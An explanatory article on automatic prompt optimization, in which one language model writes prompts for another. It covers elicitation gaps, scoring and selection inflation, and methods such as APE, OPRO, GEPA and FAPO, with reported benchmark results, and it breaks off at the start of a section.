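# Using one language model to write prompts for another, and what it shows about elicitation

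## What does it mean for one model to write a prompt for another?

*The Prompt Report*, a survey by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), defines a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative AI model. A prompt may contain instructions, worked examples, a required format, a role to play or background facts. Its wording affects the quality of the answer a good deal, and since about 2021 researchers have let language models do some of the writing. One model writes or rewrites the instructions, a second model follows them, and nothing inside the second model changes. This is usually called automatic prompt optimization. Developers like it because improving a prompt costs far less than retraining a model. It also raises a measurement problem, since it is unclear which result describes a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another.

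Many products send the model both a system prompt from the application's developer and a message from the user. The system prompt takes precedence when the two conflict, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages*. A model can rewrite either one, and *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025) has separate instructions for rewriting each.

### One request, before and after

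Suppose that a housing office uses a model to sort the emails its tenants send about repairs. (The example is invented.) A member of staff types an instruction, and a program pastes each new email beneath it:

> Summarise this email and say how urgent it is.

The office then hands that line to another model and asks for a better version. Back comes this:

> You will read an email from a tenant to a housing office. In one sentence, name the fault and the room. Then give one label: EMERGENCY for gas, flooding, bare wiring or no heating; THIS WEEK for a fault that puts a room or appliance out of use; ROUTINE for anything else. Judge by the fault, not by how upset the writer sounds. If the email reports no fault, write NO FAULT.

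The first text is the seed prompt and the second is the refined prompt. The model that sorts the emails is the target model, and its performance is measured. The model that wrote the longer text is the refiner model. One model can fill both roles, as Zehle, Heiß and colleagues (2025) note in *promptolution*, a paper on a software library for prompt optimization. The target model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses) stay fixed throughout. A rollout is one run of the target model on one email with one version of the prompt.

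The refined prompt supplies a scale for urgency. The seed prompt left "urgent" undefined, so the target model had to make up a scale, perhaps a different one each time. The rewrite probably added no skill at reading emails. The refiner also had to guess, because it wasn't told that this office treats lost heating as an emergency. A prompt can include only information its writer has or can work out, and the forms of this practice differ mostly in what information that is.

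People first wrote such prompts by hand. Schulhoff and colleagues trace the term "prompt engineering" to about 2021, though prompts themselves are older. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, collected methods that GPT-3 users had mostly shared on blogs and social media. They also proposed the "metaprompt", a general opening such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", from which the model writes its own procedure for the question. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, then tested whether a model could infer an instruction from examples. They showed it five pairs of inputs and outputs, asked what the instruction had been, and scored the reply by giving it to a model as a prompt for new examples. Over 24 simple tasks, the instructions from InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model with extra training in following instructions,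 scored 43.6 on average, against 66.4 for instructions that people wrote. Those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5. Later in 2022, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) added a search step in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. They had a model draft many instructions, scored each one on the target model and kept the best, which equalled or beat human instructions on all 24 tasks. Later work still uses this method, though the models have long been superseded.

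### Forms of the practice

The housing example is the simplest form, a single rewrite with no data. The refiner sees the seed prompt and perhaps a sentence about its purpose, but no emails, correct labels or results from the target model. The user knows much that would help but hasn't written it down. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for a written guideline that helps the user turn unstated knowledge into a full prompt. A refiner working alone has to fill the gaps with typical assumptions, which may be good enough for a thank-you letter but work less well for an office with its own rules.

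Suppose the office has a few hundred old emails that staff have labelled. It can use them to run a scored search for one prompt to serve the whole task. In the simplest version, generate-and-select, the refiner drafts several prompts, the target model tries each on the labelled emails, and the office keeps the prompt that scores highest. In reflective rewriting, the refiner also reads the target model's failures before it revises the prompt.

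*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short example of the reflective approach. The researchers split 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples equally into training and validation sets. They ran a base prompt on the training set, then sent the refiner, the model that rewrites the prompt, a single message containing the current prompt and the examples answered wrongly. The message included instructions to analyse the failures and write new variants without changing the task or the output format. The researchers used scores on the validation set to choose which variants to keep, and after at most three rounds they ran the best prompt on a separate test set. GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, both answered the examples and refined the prompt. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* splits the refiner's work into two messages, one to get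 an analysis of the failures and another to get an improved prompt based on that analysis.

A search of this kind ends in one fixed prompt. Per-input rewriting produces a new prompt for every item, so the refiner reads the same email that the target model is about to sort. Some designs combine the two. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a prompt with a general instruction and a second part that changes with the query. The system fills the second part with strategies and past failure patterns that seem relevant. Access to the item is useful, but it can lead to answer leakage, in which a capable refiner solves the problem itself and writes all or part of the solution into the prompt, leaving the target model with little to do but copy.

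Some developers train the refiner for the job. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes methods that treat prompt writing as a series of decisions and apply reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's weights towards choices that earn a higher reward. *p1* (2026) cites several examples, including PRewrite and StablePrompt. A trained refiner may receive only the seed prompt, but it still has more information to use than an untrained one because many earlier scores have shaped its weights.

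In agent systems, one model writes prompts for another while the task is under way. In *Meta-Prompting* (2024), a "conductor" model breaks a task into pieces, writes detailed instructions for an "expert" model on each piece, manages the exchange and checks the results. The conductor can see the whole task and everything the experts have returned so far, but it usually has no answer key. When an expert fails, the cause may simply be bad instructions. Developers can also tune those instructions from outside the system. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt in a multi-model system as an adjustable setting, just like numerical settings such as the weights.

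### Scoring a prompt

A scored search needs labelled items, and it matters which items do what. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) gives the standard definition of a prompt's score on a dataset, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\hat S(p, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,y) \in D} s\big(M(q; p),\, y\big)$$

$M(q; p)$ is the target model's output on question $q$ under prompt $p$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $s$ is the scoring rule. In the simplest case, $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a prompt's score is the share of questions the model gets right. The search picks the prompt with the highest score on a validation set, and the researchers report that prompt's score on a separate test set that wasn't used to choose it.

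The second set corrects for luck. If the office tries thirty prompts on forty emails, some prompts will do well partly because those forty happened to suit them. Choosing the top scorer favors prompts that got lucky, so the winning validation score is too high on average. This is called selection inflation, and it gets worse with more candidates and fewer items. Testing the winner on fresh emails removes the bias, provided the office does so only once. If it dislikes the test score and goes back to rewrite the prompts, the test set becomes a second validation set.

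### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show an ability it already has. A latent capability is an ability the model has but does not show under the current prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell, for example, had Curie, a version of GPT-3, translate French sentences into English. With OpenAI's prompt format and no worked examples, Curie scored 18.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The score rose to 33.3 with a format that gave only the word "French", a colon and the sentence, followed by "English" and another colon. This format cannot have taught the model French, since all it added to the sentence was two language names and two colons. Under OpenAI's format, GPT-3 had often not attempted a translation and had instead continued with another French sentence or a row of blanks. The size of the improvement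 is less certain than its direction, because this was a single task and OpenAI had itself published a score of 22.4 for the format that scored 18.7 here.

It is easy to observe what a model does by default by running the test items with a fixed prompt and counting the results. It is harder to establish what the model can do, because that depends on how it would respond to every possible prompt, and nobody can try them all. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) addresses a similar problem, but searches over repeated answers instead of prompts. It sorts test problems into those the model solves by default, those it solves only when a search of a stated size finds a correct answer, and those that remain unsolved even then. The paper describes these groups as observations under a finite budget, "not capability labels". Likewise, if no candidate prompt gets the model to solve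 a problem, the problem may be beyond the model, or the search may have stopped too soon.

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to divide failures by their cause in its elicitation guidelines. "Spurious" failures have little to do with underlying ability and can be fixed with a small change. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Missing knowledge can be either. METR counts it as spurious if one piece of text, placed in the prompt for every task, would supply the missing facts, and as real if each task needs its own hint. By that test, a per-input refiner that supplies a fresh hint each time may be compensating for a real weakness. METR describes its scheme as informed guesswork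 that it had not confirmed by experiment, but the distinction seems sensible.

The elicitation gap puts a number on the distance between default and best-found performance. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the class of prompts that the search may use, $B$ the search budget, $p_0$ the default prompt, and $\hat p_{\mathcal{P},B}$ the prompt that the search selects on validation items within those limits. Then

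$$\text{gap}(\mathcal{P}, B) = \hat S(\hat p_{\mathcal{P},B},\, D_{\text{test}}) - \hat S(p_0,\, D_{\text{test}})$$

In a hypothetical example, if the housing model labels 124 of 200 held-out emails correctly by default and 142 with the refined prompt, the scores are 62% and 71%, and the gap is 9 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed the headroom, which is the difference between the default score and the highest attainable score. Here the headroom is at most 38 points. The gap can also be negative, if the prompt that scored best on the validation emails does worse than the default on new ones.

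The statement has to specify the prompt class because different classes allow very different kinds of help. A search restricted to plain instructions may miss what a few worked examples would bring out. Zhou and colleagues exclude tools and chains of queries from their definition of prompt engineering, while METR asks in its guidelines for command-line access and at least basic extra training before anyone counts failures. The two procedures could give quite different but equally correct figures for the same model.

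The budget matters for a similar reason. Zehle and colleagues capped each optimizer in their comparison at one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which cost less than 15 US cents with the model they used. A team that searched for a month might find a better prompt. So a gap near zero means only that this search found no improvement among the prompts it tried, not that the model could do no better.

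The choice of default prompt also matters. Zehle and colleagues give two prompts for grade-school maths problems that say nearly the same thing, both asking for a solution in steps with the final answer between markers. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, scored 37.6% with one and 53.8% with the other. If the first is the default, switching to the second gains 16 points before any serious search begins. The difference may come from formatting rather than arithmetic, since a scoring program that reads only the text between the markers counts a correct answer placed elsewhere as an error.

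### Two ways to misjudge a model

The more common danger is probably judging a model too weak because the prompt was poor. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) disclose whether that mode was on. They imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt, no reasoning and no tools, and leads to a headline saying that AI fails at diagnosis. Their "publication elicitation gap" is different from the gap described above. It mainly measures how far the tested models lagged behind the best available, and they did not rerun any study to see whether its result would change.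 Still, their audit shows that readers can seldom tell whether a reported failure was due to the model or to how it was tested.

The opposite error is to judge a model too strong because someone tuned the prompt. The reported score may come from the validation items, or the prompt may contain the answers. METR warns that its procedure will overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. It also lists a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, because the gap suggests that the tuning fitted particular tasks. In the housing office, a refiner that has repeatedly read the same forty emails might add the line "Anything from Flat 12 is an EMERGENCY". The line could be right for all forty emails and raise the score, but it would also mark a later email from Flat 12 about a squeaky hinge as an emergency.

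## How does the refining model find a better prompt, and which steps matter?

A scored search for a prompt is an optimisation problem with a spending limit. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the stream of items that the task will produce, with $M(q;p)$ and $s$ as before. The search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[s\big(M(q;p),\,y\big)\big] \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

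*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in nearly this form. When several models work in sequence, $p$ is the list of all their prompts. The limit $B$ matters because a rollout takes time and money, especially if it includes a paid search or a slow program as well as the model call.

Nobody can compute that expectation, so every algorithm estimates it by averaging over a sample of items, and these estimates are noisy. In the housing office, a prompt that would label 60% of all emails correctly could easily score 52% or 68% on a sample of forty. Another prompt that is three points better across all emails would often score lower on the sample.

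*p1* splits the noise from the signal. Suppose that a refiner writes $N$ prompts, that the target model answers one question $m$ times under each, and that prompt $n$ has a true success rate $\theta_n$, with mean $\bar\theta$ across prompts. The measured scores will have a variance whose expected value is

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\theta_n(1-\theta_n)}{m} \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\theta_n-\bar\theta)^2$$

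The left-hand term is the spread due to luck in the target model's answers, and the right-hand term is the spread due to real differences between the prompts. Suppose two prompts have success rates of 50% and 60%. With ten answers each, luck contributes 0.0123 and the real difference contributes 0.0025, so most of the spread is luck. With a hundred answers each, luck contributes 0.0012, about half as much as the real difference.

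The experiments in *p1* used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025. Differences between prompts were clear on IFBench, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, such as mentioning a word at least three times. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, noise mostly hid the differences. When that happens, a search can't reliably pick the better prompts, no matter how well it generates them.

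### Algorithms up to 2024

Generate-and-select goes back to Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022. The refiner receives a meta-prompt, a text that asks for a prompt. *GFLOWPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a template similar to APE's. The template describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs and wrote an output for each, lists the five input-output pairs, and ends where the instruction should come. The refiner completes this text many times to produce the candidate prompts. APE can also search around the best candidates, but according to *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), its developers found that this stopped helping within a few rounds and left it off by default.

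In this scheme the refiner has no more information when it writes the thirtieth draft than when it writes the first, because it never receives the earlier drafts' results. OPRO (2023) adds those results to the meta-prompt. As Zehle and colleagues describe it, the refiner gets a task description, some examples and the candidates tried so far with their scores, and then proposes a better prompt. In the housing office example, the scores might show that prompts with a definition of "emergency" did about ten points better than prompts without one, and the refiner might then write another with a more precise definition. It would still have no information about which emails the earlier prompts got wrong.

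ProTeGi, also from 2023, supplies that information. It has a model summarise the errors from each round and revise the prompt accordingly, according to Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) in *SPRIG*. It keeps several of the best prompts at once, a method called beam search. TextGrad applies written criticism to a chain of model calls. It turns criticism of the final answer into criticism of the earlier steps that led to it, much as training a neural network passes an error signal backwards through its layers. Both methods use the word "gradient" for this feedback, but the comparison is loose, since calculus gives a true gradient exactly, while a written criticism is one model's guess about what went wrong.

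Other methods are modeled on evolution. In EvoPrompt, the refiner combines two prompts or alters one, and the method keeps the better results. SPRIG is a recent variant that looks for one system prompt to serve many tasks, so scoring each prompt takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues started from 9,000 short components, typically a sentence each, and trained a small model to predict which combinations would do well. Its ranking of unseen prompts correlated at 0.59 with their real ranking. In each round, SPRIG uses the predictor to discard half the prompts, mutates or recombines the best of the rest, and actually scores only 100 on 42 benchmarks. The resulting system prompts improved three open models from 2024 by about 10% on average, slightly less than ProTeGi prompts written separately for each task. Applying ProTeGi on top of SPRIG did better than either alone.

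MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together. According to an appendix by Agrawal and colleagues, it first runs the system on training items and saves successful runs as worked examples. At its "heavy" setting, it then prepares eighteen instructions and eighteen sets of examples. That makes 324 pairings for a single prompt and more than 100,000 for a pipeline with two prompts, so it can't try them all. It starts by treating every option as equally promising, tests some combinations, and uses the scores to estimate which options tend to appear in high-scoring combinations. Later trials favour those options, which makes the method a form of Bayesian optimisation. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, MIPROv2 needed between 2,270 and 6,926 rollouts for each benchmark.

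StablePrompt (2024) trains the refiner as well as changing the prompt. The refiner writes candidate prompts from a few random examples, and the target model's score with each prompt becomes the refiner's reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the refiner's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely, while limiting the size of each update. Chen notes that StablePrompt needs an adapted form of PPO because ordinary PPO collapses on this kind of text.

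Refiners trained this way can waste rollouts, since each update usually learns only from prompts that the refiner has just written. GFlowPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, stores old prompts with their scores and trains on them again. It also shows the refiner three earlier prompts each time, one of them from a short list of the best so far, which brings back OPRO's idea inside a training loop. Cho and colleagues compared the methods on six text-classification datasets:

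| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 65.2 |
| ProTeGi | 64.0 |
| APE | 70.1 |
| Worked examples only | 72.8 |
| GEPA | 75.2 |
| StablePrompt | 75.8 |
| GFlowPO | 78.7 |

Cho and colleagues, who developed the winning method, ran this comparison using only small open models, so the ranking deserves some caution. ProTeGi may have done poorly more because of the refiner than because of the method. They note that most methods of this type rely on powerful commercial models and often perform worse with small refiners.

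*p1* deals with the noise problem by choosing which problems to train on. Its refiner learned nothing useful when trained on all thirty AIME 2024 problems, because different prompts worked better on different problems and the effects cancelled out. Training on only the two problems where the candidate prompts' results differed most produced a system prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks.

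### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) appeared in 2025 and has become the usual baseline for new methods. Like ProTeGi, it has a model read the prompt's failures, and it combines this with an evolutionary search and an unusual rule for choosing which prompt to revise next.

GEPA begins with the seed prompt as its only candidate and two sets of labelled items, one for feedback and one for validation. On each turn, it picks a parent prompt from the pool of candidates, runs the system on three feedback items, and saves the full text of those runs, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them one at a time in rotation.

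A feedback function then scores each run and, where it can, gives the reason for the score. On IFBench, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it missed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it names the relevant articles the system still hasn't found. For a programming task, it can include the compiler's error message. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces all of this to a single number before learning from the run.

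The refiner receives the current prompt, the saved runs and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt. It is told to record "niche and domain specific factual information" from the examples, since the target model may not have that information later, and to write down any general strategy that worked. In one HotpotQA case, the seed prompt was only a request for a second search query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. The refined prompt adds a warning against rephrasing the original question and an instruction to look for the linked subject that is still missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. The refiner seems to have turned one failed item into general advice.

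GEPA then tests the new prompt on the same three items. If it does no better than its parent, GEPA drops it after a total of six rollouts. If it does better, GEPA runs it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool. HotpotQA has 300 validation items, so an accepted rewrite takes 306 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts on that benchmark. Scoring the seed prompt took the first 300, which left enough for at most 21 accepted rewrites. The three-item test avoids 300 validation rollouts for each bad rewrite it rejects, but a test that small must also reject some good ones.

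#### Choosing the parent

An obvious rule would be to revise whichever prompt has the best average. The trouble is that the search can get stuck on one decent idea and spend its whole budget failing to improve it. GEPA looks at each validation item separately. Suppose that the housing office has three candidate prompts and five validation emails, with 1 for a correct label:

| Prompt | Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Email 4 | Email 5 | Total |
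|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Prompt A does at least as well as B on every email and better on one, so GEPA removes B as a possible parent. Prompt C stays, despite having the worst total, because no other prompt gets email 5 right. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front, the set of prompts that no other prompt equals or beats on every email. GEPA then picks a parent from this set at random, weighting each prompt by the number of emails on which it has the top score. Here it would choose A four times in five and C one time in five. Prompt C may contain a useful rule that A lacks, and a revision of C could keep that rule while fixing the rest. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average, so it would not return C.

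Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by changing only the rule and keeping the rest of the method the same. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, another small open model, the seed prompts averaged 48.84. Always revising the best prompt raised the average to 54.89, and a beam search that kept four prompts raised it to 53.95. The Pareto rule reached 61.28, roughly twice the improvement from always revising the best prompt. On IFBench, always revising the best prompt scored 30.44, below the seed prompt's 36.90. This is the paper's most direct evidence about a single step, and it suggests that the choice of what to revise matters about as much as the ability to revise it, although the comparison used one trial per setting and one model.

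GEPA can also merge two lists of prompts from the same pipeline, taking the first model's prompt from one line of descent and the second model's from another. Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly but hurt Qwen3 8B. The developers think they merged at the wrong moments for Qwen3 8B.

#### The reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues tested two target models on six benchmarks, with each model refining its own prompts. Besides IFBench, HotpotQA and AIME, they used LiveBench-Math, a set of regularly updated mathematics questions; HoVer, in which the system must find the articles needed to check a claim; and PUPA, in which it must get help from an outside model without passing on the user's personal details. The averages on held-out items were as follows.

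| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| Reinforcement learning on the target model | 48.91 | not run |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | not run | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 | 66.36 |

GEPA's abstract reports a lead of more than 10% over MIPROv2, but the average lead without merging is 7.0 points on one model and 6.6 on the other. GEPA also scored higher on five of six benchmarks than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changed the target model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 on average. The exception was AIME, where GRPO scored 38.00 and GEPA 32.00. The AIME test has only thirty problems, each attempted five times, so the six-point gap amounts to about two problems.

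The gains vary by task. On GPT-4.1 mini, the HotpotQA score rose from 38.00 to 69.00, but the IFBench score rose only from 47.79 to 52.72. Gains can also come early. On PUPA, the seed prompt scored 82.26 during the search, and the first rewrite on the path to the winning prompt scored 90.99. The next two scored 94.44 and 94.67. The prompts also helped a model that hadn't written them. Those that Qwen3 8B wrote for its own use raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.00 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved working directly on GPT-4.1 mini.

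These are the developers' own figures, and other groups have had mixed results. In *p1*, for instance, GEPA improved Qwen3-4B on IFBench but not on AIME.

### From one prompt to a pipeline

No prompt can fix some failures. If the search step never finds the right article, rewording the instructions for the final answer won't help much. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, June 2026) introduces an optimizer that can change the pipeline itself. Its refiner is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which directly edits the files that define the prompts and the steps.

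FAPO runs the pipeline on training cases and records each step's inputs and outputs. A second agent sorts the failures by the step where they began and by whether a better prompt could fix them. The main agent proposes one change aimed at the largest group of failures. A reviewing agent checks that the change follows the rules, leaks no data and doesn't alter the scoring. FAPO keeps the change if the validation score improves. It edits prompts first, and changes settings or adds steps only when prompt edits have stopped helping and the failures seem to come from the pipeline's structure. The agent can read individual training cases but sees only total scores for validation and test items, which makes it harder to tailor a prompt to particular validation items.

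FAPO's pipeline for HotpotQA with GPT-4.1-mini began at 39.2% on validation items, counting only exact matches. Among the training failures, 13 were wordy answers that nearly matched, 8 were refusals to answer and 17 were simply wrong. One rewrite asked for short answers and raised the score to 65.7%. Another told the model always to answer and raised it to 70.3%. FAPO then attributed most of the remaining failures to the search steps. The request for short answers thus produced most of the improvement, probably by making correct answers match the expected text.

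Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on six benchmarks and three target models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 3-12B, with three trials for each combination. FAPO scored higher in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. The lead averaged 33.8 points on HoVer and IFBench, where FAPO changed the pipeline, and about 4.3 points on the other four benchmarks, where it changed only prompts. FAPO won 9 of the 12 prompt-only comparisons. All three losses were on AIME, where the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

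The large gains also measure something different from the small ones, because they came from structural changes to the pipeline. On HoVer, FAPO added more rounds of search. On IFBench, it added ordinary code that forces the answer to meet the constraints, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.7%, against 54.8% with GEPA. The user gets a better product, but code now does part of what the benchmark was meant to test in the model. Results also varied a lot between trials, because FAPO found a structural fix in some and not in others. For Gemma on IFBench, the standard deviation was nearly 29 points.

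Kassianik and colleagues attribute the smaller lead on prompts alone to Claude Code's repeated reasoning about failures. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that reasoning from the effects of other differences between the two systems. They did at least give GEPA a strong refiner, Claude Opus 4.6.

### What is left without the extra machinery?

All of these optimizers draft prompts, score them and keep the good ones. APE does only that, so a fair test of the steps other optimizers add is to remove them and measure how much of the gain remains. Chen built a control for this called Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search, or DCPS. It picks a few random training examples, has a fixed refiner write a prompt that fits them, scores the prompt on validation items and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It then repeats the process with new examples. DCPS never shows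 the refiner a failure, a criticism or an earlier prompt.

Chen's simplest comparison removes reinforcement learning from StablePrompt and keeps nearly everything else. The model in both roles was Gemma 1.1 7B, from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

| Task family | With PPO | Without PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (GLUE and SuperGLUE) | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| Classification (BIG-Bench) | 57.6 | 57.2 |
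| Text generation (BIG-Bench) | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| Inferring an instruction from examples | 48.7 | 44.3 |

On classification, the versions with and without PPO score within half a point of each other. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the first row runs from about two points in favour of one to two points in favour of the other. The version with PPO scores modestly higher on the remaining tasks. On the last one, the version without PPO caught up, scoring 48.6, after 100 passes through the data instead of 30, so a longer search could replace the training. Chen didn't give the PPO version the same extra passes.

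The control cost about a third as much on classification, at \$1.35 to \$1.93 a run compared with \$4.76 to \$5.96. Its runs took slightly longer, but they could use a cheaper graphics processor because the control didn't train the refiner. The saving therefore depends on rental prices and would shrink for anyone who already owns the larger machine.

#### Against GEPA

The other half of Chen's audit compares the control with GEPA on the six benchmarks that GEPA's developers used. For GPT-4.1-mini, both methods averaged 61.14, up from 50.20 with the seed prompts. On average, the control used 1,761 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA used 3,936.

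| Benchmark (GPT-4.1-mini) | Control | GEPA | Control's rollouts | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.00 | 65.00 | 1,020 | 6,871 |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.52 | 64.21 | 620 | 1,839 |
| AIME | 48.00 | 48.00 | 320 | 1,839 |
| IFBench | 51.53 | 49.83 | 620 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 94.09 | 90.10 | 920 | 2,426 |
| HoVer | 54.67 | 49.67 | 7,068 | 7,051 |

The averages are equal even though GEPA leads by six points on HotpotQA and nearly five on LiveBench-Math, because the control makes up the difference on the other benchmarks. The comparison used one seed, meaning one run of the random choices involved, and Chen did not match the budgets. The score from a single run on a few hundred test items can easily shift by several points, so the exact tie is partly chance. With Qwen3-8B the averages were also close, 62.05 for the control and 62.46 for GEPA.

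HoVer accounts for two thirds of the control's rollouts. The control at first scored only 45.67 there with 620 rollouts, and Chen then raised its budget to GEPA's level. With the original HoVer run, the control's six-benchmark average would have been 59.64, a point and a half behind GEPA rather than tied with it, for about 690 rollouts per benchmark. That result is arguably more impressive, since the control gets most of the gain with less than a fifth of GEPA's rollouts.

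The control's budget follows a simple formula:

$$\text{rollouts} = (n_v + 1)\times I$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of validation items and $I$ the number of iterations, each of which produces one candidate prompt. The extra 1 is the call to the refiner, which Chen counts as a rollout. HotpotQA used 50 validation items, so each candidate took 51 rollouts and twenty candidates took $51 \times 20 = 1{,}020$, nearly all of them used to score prompts rather than write them.

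The formula also shows that, with a fixed number of rollouts, a developer who tries more candidates must test each one on fewer items. Trying more candidates makes it more likely that one of them is very good, but harder to recognise which one. For example, the same 1,020 rollouts would cover sixty candidates on 16 items each, since $17 \times 60 = 1{,}020$, but for a prompt that is right 60% of the time, the typical error in its score would grow from about 7 points to about 12.

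Some of GEPA's six-point lead on HotpotQA could come from more careful selection and not from reading the failures. Its budget there allows at most 21 accepted rewrites, about as many as the control's twenty candidates, but it scores each one on 300 items instead of 50. Chen tested part of this explanation by giving the control 6,120 rollouts, enough for 120 candidates at 50 items each. The control's score rose to 63.67, 1.33 points behind GEPA. With Qwen3-8B, however, the same extension left it at 60.33, a point lower than before and three behind GEPA. Written feedback plausibly helps most in a pipeline like this one, where a wrong answer may start at any of several steps. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the Pareto rule or the larger validation set. Running GEPA without the feedback would be a better test.

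For many tasks, then, a capable refiner with a few examples can write good prompts, and a fair validation set is enough to find one. This seems especially true where the target model mainly needs to know what form of answer is wanted. The prompts from Chen's control were also the shortest on every benchmark. On PUPA, its prompt was 270 tokens long and scored higher than GEPA's, which was 1,180. The evidence for heavier methods is stronger on multi-step retrieval and some mathematics, but it consists of small leads in single runs.

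Searching for longer doesn't always make up the difference either. When Chen tripled the control's budget on LiveBench-Math to 1,860 rollouts, the winning prompts scored higher on the validation items and lower on the held-out ones.

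## How often does refinement help, and by how much?

The GEPA paper reports average gains of about 10 and 12 points on its two target models. Studies designed to test optimizers have mostly found smaller gains and many losses.

### The coin-flip study

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on four tasks, three times each, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. The methods were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, PromptBreeder (which is also evolutionary), a search for worked examples in the style of the DSPy software library, and the researchers' own method, PROSE. Each method tried about 100 candidate prompts on 20 training questions, and the researchers scored the winner on 100 held-out questions. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the zero-shot baseline, a prompt with no worked examples and no tuning.

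| Task | Zero-shot | Average of the six methods | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All six methods improved the average score on HelpSteer2, by as much as 6.8 points. The 49% includes the HelpSteer2 runs. If all of those runs beat zero-shot, as every method's average did, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other tasks (65%) scored below it. Most losses were small. Averaged over all four tasks, the methods gained 0.9 points, because a 4.8-point gain on HelpSteer2 outweighed small average losses on the other three.

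Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to the form of the answer. In HelpSteer2, the model must grade a text against a rubric and return the grades as JSON. Haiku can do this but writes ordinary prose by default, a pattern the researchers call "can but doesn't". The methods that reached 74 points all found the same structure independently. The other three tasks accept free text, which Haiku already writes well, so a search has little to improve.

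Their account is plausible, but they worked it out afterwards from one successful task, and the results with their second target model, Amazon Nova Lite, complicate it. With Nova Lite, only one of the six methods beat zero-shot on HelpSteer2, while four did on Feedback-Bench. With Haiku, only one had beaten zero-shot on Feedback-Bench. A required format may give a search room to improve the prompt, but whether the search can use that room seems to depend on the model.

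The researchers also blame the small training set. Scores on 20 questions are too noisy to identify the better prompts, and the methods that revise prompts repeatedly ended with training scores up to 5.6 points above their test scores. APE, which drafts and ranks prompts without revising them, had no such gap.

#### A test before the search

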